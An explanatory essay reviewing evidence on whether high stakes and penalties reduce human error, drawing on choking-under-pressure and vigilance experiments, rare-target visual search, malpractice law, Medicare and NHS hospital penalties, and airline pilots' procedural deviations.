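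The players who could win the most did worst. They reached the top level of performance in 6% of their games, compared with 22% in the middle group and 26% in the group with the smallest prizes. In one game, players had to fit nine metal quarter circles into a frame. A quarter of the low-prize group and a third of the middle group finished within two minutes, but nobody in the high-prize group did. But each group had only about 29 people, and when Ariely and colleagues compared the high-prize group's winnings with everyone else's, the difference was statistically significant in only three of the six games.

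A second experiment, with 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, separated physical effort from thinking. In one task, the students pressed two keys alternately as fast as they could. In the other, they searched grids of 12 numbers for the two in each grid that added up to 10. When the most they could earn on each task rose from $30 to $300, they did better at pressing keys and worse at adding.

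Macera (2025), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, repeated the adding task with 293 students in Chile and got a less worrying result. The higher pay was ten times the lower. With no extra practice and no advance knowledge of the task, 144 students solved 6% fewer grids for the higher pay, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another 65 students, who had up to 20 minutes to practise, solved 9% more for the higher pay, and 84 who had signed up knowing that they would be adding numbers solved 12% more.

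Surgeons and pilots choose their work and practise it for years, so they may be less prone to choking than people playing an unfamiliar game. But practice does not seem to protect people completely. Camerer and Hogarth report that professional basketball players make a smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. Ariely and colleagues cite an Australian study in which elite players shot free throws less accurately in games than in training, although tiredness may explain part of the difference.

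One explanation for choking under pressure is that people start thinking about movements they normally carry out automatically, such as a golf swing. Another is that worry takes up working memory the task needs. The psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr found evidence for each. In a 2001 study, people who had learned golf putting in front of a video camera did not choke when the pressure rose later, while people who had learned without one did. In 2005, they found that students with a large working memory capacity were better than others at hard mental arithmetic, but lost this advantage under pressure. Choking is not easy to produce on demand, however, and people did not choke as expected when other researchers tried similar arithmetic and putting tasks online, with money at stake and while pretending to record the participants.

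An audience can also make people do worse, even if they have no more money to gain. In a third experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 39 people at the University of Chicago solved anagrams in sets of three, with a minute per set and 33 cents for each anagram solved. They solved an average of 1.16 per set in private and 0.67 in front of the group. People who might be punished for an error are often watched by others, such as an inspector or a senior colleague.

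### The Yerkes–Dodson curve

Writers often explain choking under pressure by the Yerkes–Dodson law, named after two psychologists who published an experiment on animals in 1908. The animals had to learn to tell a safe area of their cage from one where they would get an electric shock, and they learned fastest when the shock was of medium strength. Psychologists later extended this result to performance in general, proposing that as people become more aroused, meaning more alert and agitated, they perform better up to a point and then worse. Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants make a related assumption, that extreme stress makes errors more likely.

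Recent research on monkeys gives the curve some support. The Medical Republic's *Why we choke under pressure* describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh trained rhesus monkeys to move a cursor quickly and accurately to a target for a small, medium, large or "jackpot" reward. The monkeys choked under pressure. Steven Chase, one of the researchers, said in theScore's *Why do players choke under pressure?* that the brain signals for planning the movement were strongest when the reward was large and weaker when it was a jackpot. He added that monkeys always choke but some people find ways to stay calm.

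The experiments with people fit the curve less well. In India, performance was about the same for prizes of 4 and 40 rupees and fell for larger prizes, so the rising half of the curve never appeared. In Nairobi, a bonus of more than a month's income produced no significant fall in any task. The tasks in the two places were very different, and people may choke more easily when they have to move quickly or beat a clock than when they can take their time over a written question.

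The curve is also hard to disprove unless researchers measure arousal separately. A supporter can explain any improvement under higher stakes by saying that people had been below their best level of arousal, and any decline by saying that the stakes pushed them past it. Ariely and colleagues expected large prizes to help in the games that required concentration. When the prizes did not help, the researchers suggested that these games might have a higher best level of arousal than the others, and that the prizes had pushed people beyond even that. This may be right, but their experiment could not test it.

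### Training, expertise and losses

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they could show only what people achieve with the knowledge they already have. Over a longer period, people can also respond to high stakes by learning. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might take a course in interpreting test results and then find the mammography problem easy. Camerer and Hogarth accept that, for this reason, laboratory studies may underestimate the effect of incentives.

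In an auction experiment, one session of experience made people's bids more consistent by about as much as raising the pay at least tenfold, according to one estimate. Experience can therefore bring some of the same improvement as higher pay, and an employer can provide it without threatening anyone.

Many of the participants were also students, who had less relevant knowledge than professionals and may be less able to turn extra effort into better answers. Enke and colleagues mention studies of auctions, game shows and professional golf that found biases among people with a lot of money at stake. But those studies did not carefully compare ordinary stakes with high ones, so the high stakes may still have reduced errors.

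Above all, these participants could win a bonus but lost none of their own money if they answered wrongly, whereas a surgeon can lose a lawsuit or a licence. The threat of such a loss might make people try harder than a bonus would, or it might make them more anxious. Camerer and Hogarth could not say how the effects of winning and losing money differ, because the university committees that approve experiments strongly object to imposing losses on participants.

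## Can the threat of a loss keep someone alert for a rare fault?

Researchers can study losses without taking participants' own money by giving them some at the start and taking part of it back for each error. Two teams have used this method to test how well people keep watch for rare events, as security officers do when they check X-rays of luggage for weapons. People usually get worse at such work over time, and they miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

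### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators, who were searching for German submarines from the air, missed some that appeared on their screens. In his test, which imitated the radar, a clock-like hand moved in regular steps over a white background, and observers had to report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call a decline in detection or speed over the course of a monitoring task the vigilance decrement.

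*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes several rival explanations for why vigilance declines during a task. Some researchers think watching uses up mental resources that a person cannot quickly replace. This view is supported by evidence that performance falls faster when the targets are hard to make out or the watcher is short of sleep. Others think the work is too dull, so people start responding without thinking or their minds wander. People do report more stray thoughts as the task goes on, and they perform better when researchers make it more varied. One study found a decline with very easy and very demanding work but not with work in between, though later research has not always confirmed this.

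According to the opportunity-cost model, people have the same mental resources at the end of a watch as at the start. But they unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing against that of other things they could think about, and gradually shift their attention to something more rewarding.

A penalty should work differently under each of these explanations. If keeping watch uses up something that only rest can restore, the threat of a loss cannot restore it, and might exhaust people sooner by making them try harder. If people are bored or have found something better to think about, the threat of a large enough loss should hold their attention. This is the earlier question of whether attention has a fixed limit or depends only on the incentive, applied to the end of a long shift.

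Part of the decline may arise because someone who has seen nothing for twenty minutes starts to demand more evidence before reporting a target, not because they are less alert. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies that link the decline more firmly to this stricter criterion and to momentary lapses than to a reduced ability to tell targets from non-targets.

### Many small losses or one large one

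Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, tested whether a loss could prevent the decline in vigilance. Participants watched a stream of photographs, each fading into the next in about 0.8 seconds. Nine in ten showed cities and the rest showed mountains. Participants had to press a key for every city and hold back for every mountain. It is easy to press for a mountain by mistake once pressing has become a habit.

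In an earlier study with the same task, the team rewarded some people with money and others with a shorter session. Both groups were more accurate overall than people who got no reward, but accuracy fell at about the same rate in every group over ten minutes.

Esterman and colleagues suspected that the way they had paid people was partly responsible. Someone who starts with $18 and loses 25 cents for each wrong press has the whole $18 at stake at the beginning, but only 25 cents by the last mountain. They therefore added a version in which participants lost all $18 if they pressed the key for a single mountain with a green border. This mountain always appeared after ten minutes, but participants believed that it could appear at any time.

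Four groups of 18 people each did the task twice. The table shows how much their sensitivity changed per minute.

| Group | First task | Change per minute | Second task | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 2 | One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 3 | No money | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 |
| 4 | One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

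Changes of 0.03 or less were too small to distinguish from zero. All three groups that faced the large loss in their second task maintained their accuracy to the end. Of the two groups that faced it in their first task, one became less accurate and the other did not. Practice alone cannot explain the improvement, because group 2 still became less accurate during its second task, when only small losses were at stake.

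These results are evidence against the idea that performance declines only because people run out of mental resources. They are consistent with another team's experiment, in which performance fell over two hours and then recovered when the researchers offered an incentive.

But ten minutes is short compared with Mackworth's two hours, and the decisive picture was certain to come. A baggage officer may work for years without seeing a bomb, so the loss she fears is much greater but far less likely on any given day. The large loss did not make people accurate on every picture either. In group 3, average sensitivity under the large loss was 3.8. An observer with that sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would still misjudge about 3% of the cities and 3% of the mountains.

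### Losing money compared with winning it

*Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* (Massar, Pu and colleagues, 2020) compared losses with gains directly. Thirty students in Singapore pressed a button as soon as a running counter appeared on a screen. They first did this for ten minutes without money, to set each student's typical reaction time. In another ten-minute run, they earned 10 cents for each response faster than their typical time. In a third, they began with $8 and lost 10 cents for each slower response. Half of the students faced the losses before the gains.

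Gains and losses sped the students up by the same amount. With either one, 60% of their responses were faster than their median without money. Their pupils also widened equally with gains and losses, a sign that they were trying equally hard. But they slowed down over the ten minutes of every run, at rates that did not differ significantly. A second experiment, which mixed gains and losses within the same run, gave nearly the same results with 30 other students.

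Losses had more influence when the students were deciding how much work to do. Massar and colleagues let them choose between a short session and a longer one that left them with more money. They were more willing to take the long session if the short one meant losing money than if the long one meant earning the same amount. In a third experiment, which tested memory for letters, participants performed better when threatened with losses than when offered gains, but only at the hardest level. A threatened loss may therefore persuade someone to accept a long watch without making them any more alert during it than a bonus would.

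A missed cancer is a far greater loss than ten cents. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study in which people reading real mammograms did not lose sensitivity over time, and they suggest that the high stakes explain this. Other differences could matter too, since people also sustain their performance better when they control the pace of the work or take breaks. In realistic studies of automated driving, however, where inattention could also kill someone, drivers got worse at noticing critical events over time.

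### Why people miss rare targets

Even a watcher who stays alert to the end of a shift is likely to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in a simulated baggage check. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe later proposed that this happens because people give up searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and because they demand more evidence before reporting a target.

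Demanding more evidence before reporting a rare fault is sensible if all errors are equally bad. In Miyazaki (2015), *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, 97 students looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. When half of the displays contained a tool, they missed 6.3% of the tools and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the other displays. When only 2% contained one, they missed 33.4% of the tools but raised false alarms on 0.13% of the other displays. Over 500 displays, 10 of them with a tool, the error rates for rare tools produce about four errors. The rates for common tools would produce about 14, because the students would find about three more tools but raise about 13 more false alarms.

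Thirteen false alarms would be well worth accepting if the three tools were bombs. A penalty for misses should bring the watcher's threshold for raising an alarm back down.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies tended to have the most extreme results, which may be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 results that met their inclusion criteria.

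Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices did. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites a study of expert mammogram readers working in a clinic, who were far more likely to miss a tumour when tumours were rare, even though patients' lives were at stake.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger, by about one standard deviation, when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An inspector whose employer promptly checked every decision would mostly hear that she had been right to pass an item, which might make her more willing to pass the next one. Feedback at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but the evidence for this came from a single publication.

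### Rewards, pledges and cameras

Some researchers have tried to reduce misses by penalizing them more heavily. In an experiment by Vidhya Navalpakkam and colleagues, which Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe, participants lost more points for missing a target than for raising a false alarm, and gained more for finding a target than for correctly saying that there was none. People then detected rare targets much better, although two other studies of reward found no such benefit. The scoring in Navalpakkam's experiment may have changed only how readily people reported a target, not how well they could tell whether one was there.

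Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested rewards in a harder search, in which people looked for three household objects at once. In one experiment, finding the rarest object earned seven points towards a £25 lottery prize and finding the most common one earned one point. In another, every object earned two points. People found the rarest object faster and missed it less often when it was worth seven points, but they still missed it more often than the most common one. The comparison used separate groups of about 35 people, and the evidence was stronger for speed than for misses. Hadjipanayi and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity or criterion, so the reward may have changed either.

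Kunar and colleagues tried to motivate people without paying them for results. In each of five experiments, people with no medical training looked through 500 images, 20 of which contained a target. In four experiments, the targets were pictures of cancers that the researchers had added to mammograms. In the fifth, people looked for a letter T among Ls. The table compares each group of 20 people who were given extra motivation with another 20 who did the same search without it.

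| Motivation | Search | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism for missing cancers | Mammograms | Fewer | More | No clear change | Lower |
| Criticism for both kinds of error | Mammograms | No clear change | More | No clear change | Lower |
| A signed pledge to do their best | Letters | Fewer | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| A signed pledge to do their best | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
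| A passage about saving lives | Mammograms | Fewer | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |

The researchers told some people that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%, regardless of their real results. Those people then missed fewer cancers but called more healthy scans suspicious. Telling others that they were doing better than average made no difference to their results. When the false criticism covered both misses and false alarms, people raised more false alarms and found no more cancers.

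The pledge in the letter search was the only treatment that raised sensitivity. This result is hard to interpret because people looking for letters made hardly any false alarms. With so few to count, someone who lowers the criterion a little seems only to find more targets, which looks the same as higher sensitivity.

Miyazaki tested the effect of being watched. In one of two sessions, two cameras filmed the students, who believed that a stranger would later analyse the recordings. When 2% of the displays contained a tool, filming reduced misses from 33.4% to 30.7%, though the effect on misses was only just statistically significant across the whole experiment. The criterion fell slightly, while sensitivity and false alarms showed no statistically significant change. Being watched seems to help a little in a simple search, although it made the anagram solvers in Chicago worse.

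The threat of a loss can improve performance in this kind of work, so the strong form of the thesis, that penalties barely change the amount of error, is wrong here. People responded faster to avoid losing 10 cents, and with some practice they maintained their accuracy for ten minutes to keep $18. Heavier penalties might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test threats such as losing a job or going to prison.

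The evidence supports the weaker claim that a threat can reduce misses but not eliminate them. Making the tools rare had multiplied misses by five, and filming the students prevented only about one miss in twelve. The filmed students still overlooked three rare tools in ten. In studies that measured both sensitivity and criterion, motivation mostly made people more willing to report a target and seldom clearly improved their ability to recognise one. An employer can also reduce misses without threatening anyone, for example by planting test faults or having a second person check each item.

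## Have lawsuits and lost payments made medical care safer?

Experimenters can threaten people with losing a few dollars, but not their careers. Researchers can study larger penalties in medicine, where patients sue doctors and insurers refuse to pay hospitals for some avoidable harm. Governments have changed these penalties at known dates and exempted the care of some patients from them, so researchers can check whether care got better or worse.

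### Errors that should never happen

England's National Health Service (NHS) keeps a list of "never events", such as operating on the wrong part of the body or leaving an instrument inside a patient. NHS Improvement's *Never Events policy and framework* (2018) defines them as wholly preventable, on the grounds that national guidance provides safeguards strong enough to stop them. One safeguard is a connector shaped so that nobody can give a medicine by the wrong route.

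NHS England (2026) provisionally counted 403 never events between April 2025 and March 2026. Wrong-site surgery accounted for 166 of them, objects left inside patients for 121 and wrong implants for 50. Besides major operations, the wrong-site category includes 38 anaesthetic blocks and 30 injections in the wrong place, 22 cases in which someone removed or sampled the wrong skin lesion, and 17 procedures meant for another patient. Only four were listed simply as the wrong procedure, and Ring's carpal tunnel release would probably have been listed with them.

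The totals for the two previous years were similar. *Never Events* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2025) gives 370 for 2023–24, and *New data lifts lid on extent of NHS surgical mistakes* (The Independent, 2025) gives over 400 for 2024–25. The rise from 370 to 403 is weak evidence that hospitals became more dangerous. If never events occur independently, two yearly totals of about this size will differ by 33 or more roughly a quarter of the time by chance.

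These figures are counts, and we can learn little from them about how often people make an error without knowing how many chances they had to make it. NHS England does not give the number of procedures. If a wrong-site error was possible in 5 million procedures, 166 errors would be a rate of about one in 30,000, and if it was possible in 10 million, the rate would be about one in 60,000. Which procedures to include is also unclear, since some of these errors can happen during any injection or mole removal. A health service that operates on more people each year will have more never events even if its staff are just as careful as before.

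The count also depends on what hospitals report and on what the list contains. Officials removed wrong-tooth extractions from the list in 2018 and some dental injections in 2019, so recent totals are not comparable with older ones. But the figures do support the weaker claim that penalties do not eliminate error, because wrong-site surgery still happens every year even though surgeons who do it face investigation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation.

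### When a lawsuit rewards care

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient has to show that the doctor owed them care, fell short of professional standards and thereby caused an injury that a court can compensate. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, cite data from 2016 to 2022 in which 31% of physicians had been sued at some point in their careers. More than 70% of the claims led to no payment. By the age of 65, up to 75% of doctors in low-risk specialties and 99% of those in high-risk ones will have faced a claim, according to *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*.

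Doctors therefore have good reason to fear lawsuits, but this fear rewards care only if careful doctors are sued less often than careless ones. Becker's formula for deterrence can be adapted to show this. Suppose that a precaution costs a doctor $c$ in time and trouble, that the chance of a penalty $P$ is $q_1$ without the precaution, and that it is $q_0$ with it. A doctor who considers only the penalty will take the precaution if

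$$c < (q_1 - q_0)P$$

In an invented case, a lawsuit costs a doctor $100,000, and a precaution lowers the chance of one from 3 in 1,000 patients to 2 in 1,000. The precaution saves the doctor an average of $100 per patient in lawsuit costs, but the lawsuits it does not prevent still cost an average of $200 per patient. Doubling the cost of a lawsuit doubles both figures. The doctor can avoid the remaining $200 only by other means, such as turning away patients who seem likely to sue.

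Insurance weakens the incentive further. Most American physicians carry malpractice insurance, and if the insurer covers 90% of the doctor's loss, the precaution is worth only $10. But Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that insurance cannot cover the stress, damage to reputation and many hours of lost time that come with being sued.

In practice, the difference between $q_1$ and $q_0$ may be small. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* reviews evidence that patients seldom file claims for real injuries and that insurers or courts pay many invalid claims. Doctors may also misjudge both probabilities. Sage and Underhill, in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, argue that physicians' beliefs about lawsuits come less from evidence than from rumours, anecdotes and the price of insurance. A doctor who thinks lawsuits are random will see no way to avoid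 them by practising better medicine.

### Thirty-seven studies of liability and quality

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest review of whether the threat of a lawsuit improves care. It covers 37 studies that compared the quality of care under higher and lower risks of being sued, most of which found no association. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link with liability and five found limited evidence. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. Of 12 studies of other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found a significant one in some of their analyses.

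Sage and Underhill, in an editorial accompanying the review, found its answer convincing but saw several weaknesses in the underlying studies. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of legal risk included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which bad care can raise. If lawsuits make doctors more careful, places with many lawsuits would look safer, but if careless doctors also attract more lawsuits, those places would look more dangerous. These effects could offset each other, so a researcher might see no association even if the threat of lawsuits made doctors more careful.

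Studies of changes in the law avoid most of this problem, but many of the changes were subtle, and doctors often don't know the law in their own state or notice when it changes. A reform can't affect how doctors practise if none of them notice it. Sage and Underhill thought that pooling such reforms with larger differences in legal risk might have biased the review towards finding no effect.

They also suggested a simpler explanation for the results, that most errors may not come from a lack of external motivation. Doctors already care about their patients, their reputation and doing their job well. If a surgeon is trying as hard as Ring was, a slightly larger chance of a lawsuit adds little motivation.

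Most of this research compares more liability with less, so it doesn't show what would happen if patients could not sue at all. The American military is a rare setting where researchers can study that question.

### Soldiers who cannot sue

Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital. Their spouses and children can, and everyone can sue a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate how the threat of a lawsuit changes treatment.

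Frakes and Gruber compared the gap between soldiers and their families in military hospitals, where only the families could sue, with the gap in civilian hospitals, where both could. Simply comparing soldiers with civilians, or military hospitals with civilian ones, would not isolate the effect of the law, because soldiers differ from other patients in age and fitness, and military hospitals may treat everyone differently. Frakes and Gruber also used closures of hospitals on military bases, which push patients towards civilian care for reasons unrelated to their own health. This reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of patients' choice of hospital for an effect of the law.

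Researchers found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the saving seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, which discusses the research.

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. In terms of signal detection theory, they have lowered their criterion for suspecting an illness. Frakes and Gruber could not detect worse outcomes among soldiers who went without the extra tests in military hospitals, which suggests that much of the extra care was of little use to patients.

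Immunity may have caused harm that went undetected. Soldiers are mostly young and fit, so few of them die in hospital, and a small increase in deaths or complications would be hard to see. The doctors also still had reasons to be careful, because they cared about their reputations and their patients.

The effect on spending was modest, and the researchers took it as a sign that defensive medicine accounts for only a limited part of American health spending. Fear of lawsuits does not always lead to more intervention. When the same two researchers studied childbirth in the military system, immunity was followed by more caesarean sections and had no detectable effect on how mothers and babies fared.

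Defensive medicine can also mean avoiding risky patients or procedures. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* cites a survey of 282 physicians who had recently faced a claim. After the claim, 36% ordered more tests, 22% avoided certain patients and 20% avoided certain procedures. Calabresi predicted this response for drivers who cannot control their lapses.

A lawsuit may also make it harder for a doctor to work well. The same review describes a survey of 7,164 American surgeons, a quarter of whom had been involved in a malpractice suit in the previous two years. Those who had been were more likely to be burnt out or depressed. The survey cannot establish whether the lawsuit or the distress came first, since an exhausted surgeon may be more likely to make an error that leads to a lawsuit.

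### What happens when states limit damages

American states have reduced the threat of lawsuits less drastically than the military has. Many have capped damages for pain and suffering, but not compensation for medical bills or lost earnings. If the prospect of large awards had been preventing errors, care should have worsened after the caps took effect.

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on these and other legal reforms. They gave more weight to studies that followed states before and after a change in the law than to those that compared different states at one point in time. They concluded that caps reduce doctors' legal risk, reduce the use of some services and attract more doctors to a state, generally without making patients worse off.

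Tests and scans, the classic examples of defensive medicine, did not fit this pattern well. Some researchers found that caps reduced them, others found no change, and one study found that spending on imaging for older patients rose. Findings on caesarean sections and other interventions in childbirth were also mixed. Across all types of reform, ten results showed a decrease, ten an increase and 30 no detectable change.

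The evidence on safety is more worrying than the overall conclusion suggests. Outside obstetrics, researchers found no detectable change after caps in deaths from coronary heart disease, deaths after a hospital stay or admissions that antibiotics could have prevented. Two studies found fewer accidental deaths not involving vehicles. But one study found more deaths from medical and surgical complications, and another, by Zabinski and Black, found more non-fatal safety incidents in hospitals. These two outcomes are more closely tied to medical error than heart disease deaths, because most people who die of heart disease would have died however well their doctors treated them. A threat that prevented some errors could therefore reduce complications without changing overall death rates.

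Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that the many results showing no effect are hard to interpret. A study may find nothing because the law made no difference, or because its estimate was too imprecise to detect a difference that mattered. Imprecise estimates are common in research on state laws, since there are only 50 states and many changed several laws at once. Their review had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared in January 2026, and the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in fewer lawsuits, paid for the research.

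### Changing the standard instead of the penalty

A state can also change the standard of care that courts use to decide whether a doctor was negligent. Frakes and Jena (2016) studied such changes in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* Some required doctors to meet a higher clinical standard than before, while others arguably tolerated a lower one. They used hospital discharge records to measure quality by outcomes such as avoidable complications.

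They found that care may improve when the law demands a higher standard. The improvement, which included fewer injuries to mothers during childbirth, appeared in places where the quality of care had been low and had more room to rise. They detected no change where quality was already high. They also found no evidence that care got worse when the legal standard fell or when states capped damages.

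This is some of the best evidence that malpractice law can make care safer. It also fits the distinction between mistakes and slips. Following an outdated practice is a mistake, and a doctor can learn a better practice from a new standard, but not from a larger award for pain and suffering. Neither change would do much for a surgeon who knows the right operation but has forgotten which patient needs it.

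### Medicare stops paying

Individual doctors have limited power over staffing, equipment and schedules. Sage and Underhill favour making hospitals primarily responsible for malpractice, because hospitals can reorganise the work. In October 2008, Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, introduced a financial penalty for hospitals. It had previously paid a hospital extra when a complication required more treatment, even if the hospital had caused it. It stopped making the extra payment for a list of conditions acquired in hospital, including certain infections, severe pressure sores and injuries from falls.

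Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, found no measurable effect of the policy on two infections on the list, bloodstream infections from catheters placed in large veins and urinary infections from bladder catheters. They compared the trends in these infections with the trend in pneumonia among patients on ventilators, for which Medicare had not changed its payments. This comparison helps separate the policy's effect from improvements in infection control that were happening anyway.

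*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, Daniels and colleagues, 2015) reached a different conclusion about the same two infections. In data from nursing units at 1,381 hospitals, the trends in both infections improved after the policy began, but the trends in pressure sores and injurious falls did not. Waters and colleagues noted strong evidence that better procedures prevent the infections, but less evidence that they prevent sores and falls. On this account, a financial penalty helps when a hospital knows what to do but has not been doing it consistently. Camerer and Hogarth's review of experiments found much the same for individuals.

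Other studies also found some benefit. Risha Gidwani and colleagues at Stanford found that Medicare's payment reforms had reduced at least two preventable conditions (described in Bach, 2014). Another team reasoned that a Medicare penalty should matter most to hospitals that get much of their income from Medicare. Their analysis of 867,584 patients, summarised in *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment Program on HACs* (Mathias, 2017), found larger declines in some conditions at hospitals that relied more on Medicare, but the pattern was uneven. Compared with the quarter of hospitals that relied on Medicare least, the second quarter had a larger decline in a combined measure of six conditions, and the third quarter had a larger decline in urinary infections.

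A fall in recorded complications can also be misleading, because hospitals supply the records that determine whether they get paid, and describing an infection differently is usually easier than preventing it. *Impact of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, by Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues, found that hospitals billed for fewer catheter infections immediately after the policy took effect. Infection control rarely improves that quickly, and the researchers warned that hospitals might only have changed how they coded the infections.

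Medicare later added a broader penalty for hospitals in the worst quarter of the country for these conditions. Because the penalty depends on rank, a quarter of hospitals will always be in that group, however much they all improve. In *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, Gai (2025) compared infections after two operations that counted towards the penalty, abdominal hysterectomy and colon surgery, with infections after other operations. The study ran from January 2012 to September 2015, covering periods before and after the programme began. The penalty had no statistically significant effect, though Gai advised caution in interpreting this result.

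It is therefore hard to tell whether the strong form of the thesis holds for hospitals. Lost payments may have reduced some infections that staff already knew how to prevent, but researchers disagree even about this.

### England drops its fines

England, by contrast, abandoned financial penalties for never events. When the government expanded its list of these events for 2011–12, the local bodies that buy care for the NHS could impose financial penalties on hospitals. The Department of Health's *The list of "never events" 2011/12* quotes a respondent who agreed entirely with the penalties. A few years later, NHS England proposed letting these buyers waive their right to recover costs if a hospital disclosed an error early, because the threat of losing money could discourage honest reporting. NHS Improvement removed the financial sanctions altogether in January 2018, after hearing in a consultation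 that they reinforced the perception of a "blame culture". It said that preventing never events remained just as important.

If the sanctions had been preventing a large share of these errors, never events should have become much more common after the sanctions ended in 2018. Recent totals of around 400 a year show no sign of such a rise. But this evidence is weak, because the NHS changed the list of never events at the same time and no comparable group of English hospitals kept the sanctions. Hospitals might also have become more willing to report errors, which would raise the count even if care was no worse.

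NHS England (2024) found that the types of never event that became less common were largely those with physical safeguards, such as equipment that fits only the right device. Preventing wrong-site surgery, wrong implants and objects left inside patients depends mainly on staff following procedures and checking one another's work, and these events remained about as common as before. NHS Improvement had already warned in its policy that one person checking another is not a strong barrier, because the checker can make errors too. Many never events were therefore not wholly preventable by the policy's own definition.

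NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* reports that 66% of the 864 respondents considered the system unfit for purpose, while only 8% considered it effective. In September 2025, NHS England announced work on a replacement in its *Never Events framework*, but hospitals must keep recording never events in the meantime.

One type of error, connecting patients who needed oxygen to an outlet for ordinary air, did become much rarer after the fines ended. A national safety alert told hospitals to buy devices that did not need the air outlets, throw away nearly all the flowmeters that connected to them and cap the outlets they no longer used. Where the flowmeters were gone, even a tired nurse could not make this mistake. Reported misconnections fell from 50 in 2018–19 to 8 in 2022–23. NHS England thought the fall was probably due to removing the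 equipment, rather than to putting the error on the list of never events.

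## Why do airline pilots, who would die in the crash, still make errors?

If the prospect of a terrible loss could eliminate error in skilled people, it should do so among airline pilots. A pilot who makes a serious enough error can die with the passengers, and no insurer can take over that loss. A surgeon who operates on the wrong hand, by contrast, goes home unhurt, and an insurer may pay most of the damages.

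### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

Between 2005 and 2008 Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, sat behind the crews on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from the airline's written procedures. He and the NASA scientist Key Dismukes were studying two defences against error, checklists and monitoring. Pilots use checklists to confirm that they have set the important controls. Monitoring means keeping track of the aircraft and of what the other pilot is doing.

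Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, report 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 were in the use of checklists, 391 in monitoring and 314 in operating the aircraft. Every flight had at least one, and the most on any flight was 38. They avoided the word "error" because some deviations were sensible, as when a pilot answered a controller first and made a routine announcement a few seconds late.

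The pilots or someone else, such as an air traffic controller, corrected only 18% of the deviations. The table shows how much this rate varied among some of the common types.

| Deviation | Times observed | Times corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Required announcement late or left out | 211 | 12 |
| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 |
| Systems or controls set wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Controls checked once, from the list, instead of twice | 48 | 1 |
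| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Error on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |

Crews often corrected errors that would soon have had a visible effect but rarely corrected those that only weakened a safeguard. Captains who were monitoring corrected 28% of the deviations made by a first officer at the controls, while first officers who were monitoring corrected only 12% of the captains' deviations. Berman could not tell from his seat whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about them.

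Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities, so these pilots were not careless. But a flight offers many opportunities for error. At one airline, the ten checklists for a flight contained 197 items, and a pilot could go wrong on each of them in several ways. If a crew handled each item correctly 99.5% of the time, and errors were independent, it would still make at least one checklist error on about 63% of flights.

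The counts are rough because no second observer checked Berman's notes. He judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and he usually could not tell a slip from a deliberate shortcut. His presence may also have made the crews more careful than usual.

### Looking without seeing

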